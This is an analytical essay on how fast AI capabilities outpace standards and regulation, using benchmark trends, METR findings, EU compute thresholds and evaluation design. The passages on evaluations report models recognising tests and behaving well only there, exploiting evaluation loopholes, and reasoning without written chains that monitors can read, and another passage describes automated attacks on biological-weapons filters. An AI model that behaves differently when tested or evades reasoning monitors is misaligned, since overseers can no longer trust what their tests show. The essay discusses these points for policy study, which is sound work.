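The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from over three dozen benchmarks into one score, using at least four results for each model. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year.

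The record in November 2026 was 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set it. Epoch's trend line was at 168 that week, and the 90% prediction interval for the next record model runs from about 164 to 174. The new record is at the top of the range expected from steady progress, and one such score is weak evidence of a faster trend.

The index covers more subjects than the time horizon, but it hides how uneven a model's abilities are. A model that improves a lot at mathematics and not at all at reading a diagram simply gets a higher score. The scale also has no true zero. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares such scales to degrees Celsius, where 2°C is warmer than 1°C but not twice as hot. So it makes sense to say a model gained 14 points, but not that it became 10% more capable.

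### From a delay to a capability gap

If the time horizon doubles every d months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a lag of 36 months, the factor is about 35 if d is seven and 512 if d is four. If a committee fixed its text when GPT-5 was the best model, then at the slower rate the text would apply to models that can finish tasks that take a person about two weeks of work. At the faster rate, the models could finish tasks that take a person about seven months of work.

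The index grows linearly, so three years at 14 points a year adds 42 points. A model 42 points below the current record would score 132. The September 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 132.7. It came out 26 months before Claude Fable 5.2, rather than 36, partly because the new record is above the trend and partly because Gemini 1.5 Pro was not a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1-mini, released 12 days before that version of Gemini, scored almost four points more.

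A standard also keeps ageing after it comes into force. Suppose its content is L years old on the first day and a new edition, with content of the same age, replaces it after R years. The content's age then rises steadily from L to L + R, and its average is

L + R/2

With a lag of three years and a new edition every five, the content in force is five and a half years old on average and eight years old just before it is replaced. The second edition of IEC 61508 will have been current for almost 17 years when the third appears, so the average age of its content would be over eight years even with no lag.

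For the index, the average gap is simply the growth over the average age, or 77 points in this example. For the time horizon it is larger than the average age suggests, because exponential growth puts most of the increase at the end. The average factor over the life of an edition is

2^(L/d) × (2^(R/d) − 1) / ((R/d) × ln 2)

With a seven-month doubling time, the growth factor is about 690 at the average age of five and a half years, but the average growth factor across all ages is over 2,200. A standard that was only slightly out of date for most of its life could be badly out of date in its last year.

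### Twenty-six months for EN 18286

The EU's first harmonised AI standard, EN 18286, is a good test because both dates are known. Its public draft came out in October 2025, and the first high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027, about 26 months later. By the formula, the time horizon will grow over that period by a factor of 13 if it doubles every seven months, or about 90 if it doubles every four. At 14 points a year, the index will rise by 30 points.

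Half of this period has already passed. In October 2025 the best model on the index was GPT-5 Pro, at 150.3. In the 13 months since, the record has risen by almost 24 points, about as much as it rose in the 31 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 Pro. If it rises at 14 points a year from here, it will reach 189 by December 2027, 39 points above GPT-5 Pro. If Claude Fable 5.2 is an outlier and the record returns to Epoch's trend, the total rise since GPT-5 Pro will be about 33 points, which is still more than the formula gave.

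These figures are slightly uncertain because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in. For example, it has scored Gemini 3 Pro at both 154.0 and 153.1. The choice of starting date affects the figures much more. The committee could still change its text after the public draft, so the lag could instead be counted from July 2026, when CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version. That would shorten the lag to about 17 months and lower the two factors to about 5 and 19.

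The growth also applies to the best models, while EN 18286 covers products such as software for ranking job applicants. Many of these products will run on older or smaller models, so the gap will be smaller for a typical product than at the frontier.

### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

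The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central figure at 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

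METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports these judgements.

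The public index provides a rough check on the pace. Its record score rose about 13 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5.2. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, which falls between METR's figures for Anthropic and for all developers. But each rate depends on only two models, so a slightly weaker record in November would have changed the result noticeably.

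If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that half of past progress came from better software and half from more computing power. To double the total without faster growth in computing power, software has to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if experiments matter as much as labour, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of two to three times, which requires a labour speed-up of four to nine times, and then raises the labour estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

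Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it shows that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically accelerating progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but said it based this on what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed.

### Forecasts of automated AI research in 2027

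Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the contributors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

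They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's judgement about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up in research gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
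| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Most of these dates fall before the EU's first high-risk duties begin. But their agreement means less than it seems to, because the methods rely on much the same recent evidence, a lot of it from one company. METR's assessment was also the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues say that their model was wrong and that they haven't settled on why. In August, even their most aggressive assumptions implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. Keeping only the runs that match the new data makes the model fit November 2026, but doesn't show that it will be right about 2027.

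If the forecasts are right, assuming a steady doubling time will stop being useful within about a year. A three-year standards project that started in December 2026 would begin before AI could replace human researchers and finish about two years after it could. Neither scale includes data from a period when AI could do this.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, for example because data or energy runs short. It could equally continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and the report doesn't commit to one outcome.

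Another argument concerns reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Developers first devoted a small share of their computing power to it, then quickly increased that share. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large part of the computing budget and can no longer grow faster than the budget itself. METR's November assessment is evidence against that timing, at least at Anthropic, but the slowdown could still come later.

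*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) suggests that a jump in AI capability in the spring of 2026 may have come from a one-off increase in training compute. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, was still on its earlier trend. The compute explanation is harder to apply to later models, because METR found that growth in computing power doesn't account for the acceleration at Anthropic.

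Cotra expects the gains to compound, but Cotra's arithmetic also gives a reason to be cautious about predicting further acceleration. If making researchers ten times as fast only doubles the pace of progress, and each new idea takes more work to find, AI has to keep speeding researchers up just to maintain that pace. Progress will accelerate only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. METR's assessment covers too short a period to show whether it does.

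Even if models keep improving quickly, their effects may come later. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it's unclear how far the results apply to more complex work. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A regulator concerned with hospital accidents therefore has more time than one concerned with how attackers could use the newest model.

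### Short, middle and long lags

The table combines three lags with three rates of progress. The two-year lag is a little shorter than both the wait for EN 18286 and the time the 2023 proposal on dangerous-capability evaluations took to become an EU duty. The lag of five and a half years is the average age from the example with a three-year lag and a five-year revision interval. The eleven-year lag is the median time from research to obligation in the earlier case histories.

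The present pace is 14 index points a year, with a doubling time of four to seven months. Half that pace, 7 points a year, is close to the 6 points a year recorded before reasoning models. Doubling the pace assumes that METR's estimate for Anthropic holds for all developers, which is generous because METR's figure for all developers was 1.4 times. It also counts some of the acceleration twice, since Epoch's 14 points a year already includes models released up to June 2026.

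| Lag | Half the present pace | Present pace | Twice the present pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Horizon 3 to 8 times longer; 14 points | 11 to 64 times; 28 points | 116 to 4,100 times; 56 points |
| 5.5 years | 26 to 300 times; 39 points | 690 to 93,000 times; 77 points | 475,000 to 8.6 billion times; 154 points |
| 11 years | 690 to 93,000 times; 77 points | 475,000 to 8.6 billion times; 154 points | Over 200 billion times; 308 points |

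A committee can use the top row for planning. Even at half the present pace, two years of progress would make the horizon at least three times as long, and the committee can ask whether its draft would still work then. In the other rows, the horizons soon become too long to interpret. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, the middle cell implies tasks that would take one person between four and about 550 working years. Nobody has a set of such tasks or knows what it would mean to fail half of them.

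The index also fails, though less obviously. A model 154 points below the current record would score 20, whereas one of the weakest chatbots in Epoch's data, from April 2023, scores 54.

### Which input matters most

Starting from a lag of five and a half years, the present pace and a four-month doubling time, changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input changed | Number of doublings | Index points |
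|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 77 |
| Lag, from 2 to 11 years | 6 to 33 | 28 to 154 |
| Pace, from half to twice the present one | 8 to 33 | 39 to 154 |
| Doubling time of seven months instead of four | 9.4 | No change |

For a new finding that has no rule yet, the lag and the pace matter about equally, with the lag slightly ahead because its range is wider. For EN 18286, whose date of application is fixed, the pace matters far more. Moving the starting date from the draft to the adopted text lowers the number of doublings from 6.5 to about 4, while halving or doubling the pace gives a range of 3 to 13.

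The number of capability doublings during the delay is L/d, the lag divided by the doubling time, so halving the lag offsets a doubling of the pace. IEC standards published in 2025 took an average of 33 months to develop. If the pace of AI progress has doubled, an IEC committee on AI would have to finish a standard in about 16 months to keep the number of doublings the same as before.

The choice of measure can matter as much as either input. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests how well models answer when they can't write out their reasoning first. Across 43 benchmarks, the best models had a time horizon of about three minutes, which had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in 36 months, compared with 35-fold or 512-fold for the ordinary horizon. The ordinary horizon is a better guide to what models can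 do, because they normally can write out their reasoning. But a requirement about monitoring a model's written reasoning might depend more on the slower trend.

Small changes in the estimated doubling time have already moved forecasts. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because it was unclear which horizon, if any, would correspond to automated coding, and people disagreed about whether the doublings would speed up.

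### Why a five-year extrapolation is weak evidence

METR drew an exponential curve because it fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because METR has seen no sign of growth slowing down. But METR points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and that small differences in the data at that stage lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off. Growth could therefore still level off in 2029, even though the exponential has fitted well so far.

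If growth stays exponential, the 95% confidence interval for the recent doubling time, 104 to 158 days, implies that the horizon would grow by a factor of 3,000 to 193,000 over five years. That 64-fold range reflects statistical error alone and does not account for a possible change in the trend.

Trends in AI capability do change. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Someone who started from Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 and applied the index's old rate of 6 points a year would have expected the record score to rise by about 13 points by November 2026. It rose by 41 points, about three times as much.

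Progress in that case was faster than the old trend, but a forecast can also be wrong because progress turns out slower. In February 2026, Sky News' *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that small changes to METR's tests could have meaningfully changed the results, and that progress could as easily be slowing down as speeding up. The evidence for acceleration has become stronger since then, but METR's tests still can't reliably measure a horizon above 16 hours. Even the smallest growth in the table goes past that limit, from 12 hours to 39.

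These errors distort shorter forecasts much less. If the true doubling time is five months and a planner assumes four, the planner will overestimate growth by a factor of 2.3 over two years and by a factor of eight over five years.

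## Whether a capability gap is also an assurance gap

The capability gap shows how much AI improves before a requirement applies, but not whether the requirement still works. An assurance gap is the part of a system's risk that the requirements in force don't oblige anyone to examine, and an old standard need not have one. Inferring an assurance gap from a capability gap takes three premises:

1. AI becomes more capable during the delay.
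2. New capabilities create new hazards.
3. Requirements written earlier don't cover those hazards.

If all three are true, nobody has to examine the new hazards, and assurance falls behind.

The best models become more capable during a typical delay, as measured by both time horizons and index scores. Whether that creates hazards depends on the capability. A car that gets better at recognising skateboarders is safer, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a capability that makes oversight harder. Developers can catch some problems by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A 2025 rule requiring developers to monitor written reasoning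 would still apply to these models, but the monitoring would catch fewer problems.

Hazards can also appear when capability hasn't changed. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a model's risk depends on its permissions and connections as well as its abilities. If a hospital lets an unchanged model alter prescriptions instead of only suggesting them, it creates a new hazard and possibly an assurance gap, even though there is no capability gap.

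### Requirements that don't name a capability

One objection to the third premise is that many requirements don't refer to what a system can do. For example, EN 18286 requires a company to have procedures for testing its product and reporting incidents, which makes as much sense for a model that can finish two-month tasks as for one that can finish two-hour tasks.

The older standards support this objection. The safety lifecycle in IEC 61508 has lasted since the 1990 draft, but the standard's one line on AI was written for a technology that few people now call AI. In aviation, the parts of DO-178B about programming methods also became outdated before the rest.

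People applying a general duty to assess risk can overlook a hazard, as happened at the FDA with deliberate attacks on medical devices. The EU's general-purpose AI code has a similar weakness. It asks companies for measurable risk tiers and quantitative indicators, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds too little guidance on turning these into a working risk management system. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system meets the definition.

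A rule about process can stay current for decades, but only because it leaves the details to guidance, tests and the judgement of whoever applies it, all of which can still go out of date.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Some AI rules contain a number. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends such thresholds as objective and usable before anyone knows what a model can do, but accepts that technical progress will make any fixed number outdated.

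In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* placed 10²⁵ operations at the frontier and 10²⁶ above it. A month later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast how many models would exceed each level. Its estimate of 23 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 was close to Epoch AI's count of 24. The table's 2025 to 2027 figures for models above 10²⁵ are derived from the forecast's yearly growth rates.

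| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ operations (median) | Models above 10²⁶ operations (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

If this is roughly right, the threshold now covers many models well behind the frontier. That fits badly with the act's wording. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the fixed threshold falls further behind the definition as the frontier advances.

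The threshold can also miss capable models, which matters more for safety. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 10²⁴ a little over three years later. Developers can also move computation from training to use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass. A model that reasons at length or samples many answers might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold. These figures are illustrative, but Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including extra computation while the model produces its answer. None of the three threshold regimes Ansari compares, in the EU, the United States and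 Britain, attaches a duty to computation used after training.

If the EU AI Act's compute threshold becomes outdated, the Commission can change it without a new act of Parliament. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and only one of the act's criteria for that decision concerns computation. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ operations.

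But someone at the Commission has to notice the model and examine it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026. On the forecast above, that is about one person for every two models over the threshold, not counting models below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no regime has an independent technical way to check the amount of computation that developers report.

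### Evaluations that wear out

As models improve, a test can become too easy to show how much they differ in ability. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 80 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability. One model scores 98 and another scores 99, but the second can break into networks that the first cannot. Both must have safeguards, but the test no longer helps anyone decide how strong those safeguards should be. METR's software tasks are becoming less useful for the same reason.

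Tests also lose value when models recognise them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 5% of the situations that matter, but recognises four out of five tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see dangerous behaviour in only 1% of trials. In 100 trials, they have a 37% chance of seeing none. If the model recognised none of the tests, that chance would be 0.6%.

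The EU code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations instead of naming a specific test that would become outdated. A developer can comply by running the best test available, even if that test is poor. This isn't strictly an assurance gap, because the developer must still examine the risk, but a poor test gives the public little assurance.

### When a slow response makes the gap wider

Sienicki and Sienicki show that assurance doesn't necessarily fall further behind every year, even if new hazards appear that existing requirements don't cover and standards take longer to write than models take to improve. The time an institution takes to respond to a change is different from the rate at which its controls improve relative to the demands on them.

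Suppose AI developers create one new hazard every three months, and a regulator needs 12 months to write a safeguard against each. By the time one safeguard is ready, four more hazards have appeared. If the regulator has four teams working in parallel, it finishes a safeguard every three months once the first is done, and the backlog stops growing. With two teams, it finishes only two a year, so the backlog grows by two hazards a year.

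| Time since the start | Hazards without a safeguard, four teams | Hazards without a safeguard, two teams |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 | 12 |
| 10 years | 4 | 22 |

Each safeguard takes 12 months of work in both cases. With two teams, new hazards also wait longer and longer for a team to become free. The regulator could fix this by hiring two more teams, without doing any of the work faster.

If the Epoch index rises by a steady 14 points a year, a standard with a constant two-year lag has a constant capability gap of 28 points. The gap widens if the lag grows or if progress speeds up, as METR found at Anthropic.

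A stable gap can still be unsafe, because one of the regulator's four outstanding hazards might outweigh the other three. A widening gap can be harmless for a while if existing restrictions cover the new hazards. For instance, a ban on connecting a model to the internet limits what it can do with hacking skills discovered after the ban was written.

The harm from a slow response also depends on whether deployment waits for it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a developer can postpone deployment until an adequate response is ready. The FDA can require this for many medical devices, so a slow review delays the product rather than exposing patients to it, though patients who need the device may suffer from the delay. Neither the EU nor California requires official approval before a company releases a frontier model, so people there can be exposed to a hazard until the response is ready.

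### Whether there is anything to write down

Speeding up a standards committee would help little if nobody had a reliable method to put in the standard. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk immature, with few quantitative benchmarks.

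Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, might eventually provide a better method. Testing covers only the situations that testers try, whereas a good explanation of how a model works could help predict what it will do in others. That would be especially useful for failures too rare to find by testing.

But a convincing explanation can be wrong. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it checked many points in the brain without allowing for chance matches. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, for example, checking 50,000 points would produce about 50 false alarms. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that AI research has the same problem,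 because several common methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which haven't learned anything. If a standard required one of these methods, an auditor could mistake noise for evidence and approve a model.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of its tools already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

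The objection that the shortage begins in research, not in committees, seems right for the newest hazards. But committees could quickly become the source of delay. If a method became reliable in 18 months and a committee only then began a project of IEC's average length, 33 months, the standard would appear more than four years from now. The committee could save time by starting before the method is ready, but it would risk choosing one that fails, as most early defences against adversarial examples did.

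The objection is weaker for hazards that people already know how to control. Companies know how to keep records, restrict access and report incidents. Even where no reliable method exists, a regulator can restrict what a system may be used for, or require the developer to show that it is safe. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 does something close to this by making no provision for AI software that known methods cannot make safe enough. A strict rule of this kind would leave no assurance gap, but it could keep useful products off the market for years.

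### Using AI to write and test standards

If AI speeds up AI research, it might speed up standards work too. The possible savings differ a lot from step to step.

| Step | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Write a first text, compare it with other standards and sort comments | Reaching agreement among members |
| Testing | Search for weaknesses in a proposed method | Deciding how much risk is acceptable |
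| Formalising | Turn requirements into precise statements that software can check | Settling what a vague requirement means |
| Consultation and voting | Summarise the text and the objections | Fixed periods for comments and votes |
| Legal recognition | Check the text against the law | An official decision |
| Compliance | Help companies change their products | Replacing equipment and retraining staff |

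Testing has the clearest results so far, such as the weakness that Claude Mythos Preview found in the signature algorithm HAWK. Anthropic has also automated some testing of its own safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who are paid for the ones they find, but it had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, and attacking one company's filter is a better-defined task than deciding what every company should have to test. But a committee that could run thousands of attacks on a proposed method in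 a week would learn sooner whether to drop it.

Formalising a requirement lets engineers prove that a program meets it. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists research on language models that make such proofs feasible for software at a much larger scale. This could help with conventional safety software, but it helps less where the requirement is vague, as with detecting every pedestrian.

The procedure limits how much time AI can save. Under ISO and IEC rules, the minimum periods for comments on one committee draft, the enquiry vote and the final vote add up to 26 weeks, or six months. In a 33-month project, that leaves 27 months for everything else. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, the project would take a little under nine months. That is probably too optimistic, because members spend part of the 27 months persuading one another, and AI can also write objections that the committee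 has to answer.

Eliminating the 27 months would still leave eight years and nine months of a typical 11-year lag from research to obligation. It would barely shorten the 26 months between the public draft of EN 18286 and the first high-risk duties, because the main text already existed when that period began.

A shortage of text may not be the main problem. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that companies are unsure which standards and frameworks to follow. Its roadmap for standards bodies includes faster development, but only after a first phase of making existing efforts more coherent. A committee that used AI to produce drafts with less effort could easily make the confusion worse.

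### Institutions and the pace of effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulations and safety risks.

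*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind the underlying innovations, largely because of safety. If that is right, a large capability gap at the frontier may take a long time to reach hospitals and factories, and a committee writing a standard for medical software would have more time than the index suggests. But it would be a mistake to relax safety requirements because adoption is slow, since the requirements are part of the reason it's slow.

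Slow institutions offer much less protection against people who don't need anyone's permission. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, without a procurement process or a certificate. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want society's resilience to become a central defence, alongside efforts to align the models. For a hospital, that might mean keeping backups and being able to treat patients while its computers are down. A requirement to do this would go out of date slowly, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got in.

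They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Breaking into a computer is easy to check, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Writing a good safety standard is open-ended, and it may take years to learn whether the standard worked. If the chasm persists, AI will probably help attackers more than it helps standards committees, and the assurance gap could widen fastest in cybersecurity.

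Standards bodies are institutions too, so the same argument predicts that they will change slowly. But Kapoor and colleagues go on to ask whether bottlenecks such as clinical trials could be made faster, for example by doing more drug testing in simulation. A standards body could examine its own delays in the same way. A 12-week consultation gives a national body time to find errors, just as a long trial gives side effects time to appear. But delaying a finding until a researcher can get travel money for a meeting adds no safety.
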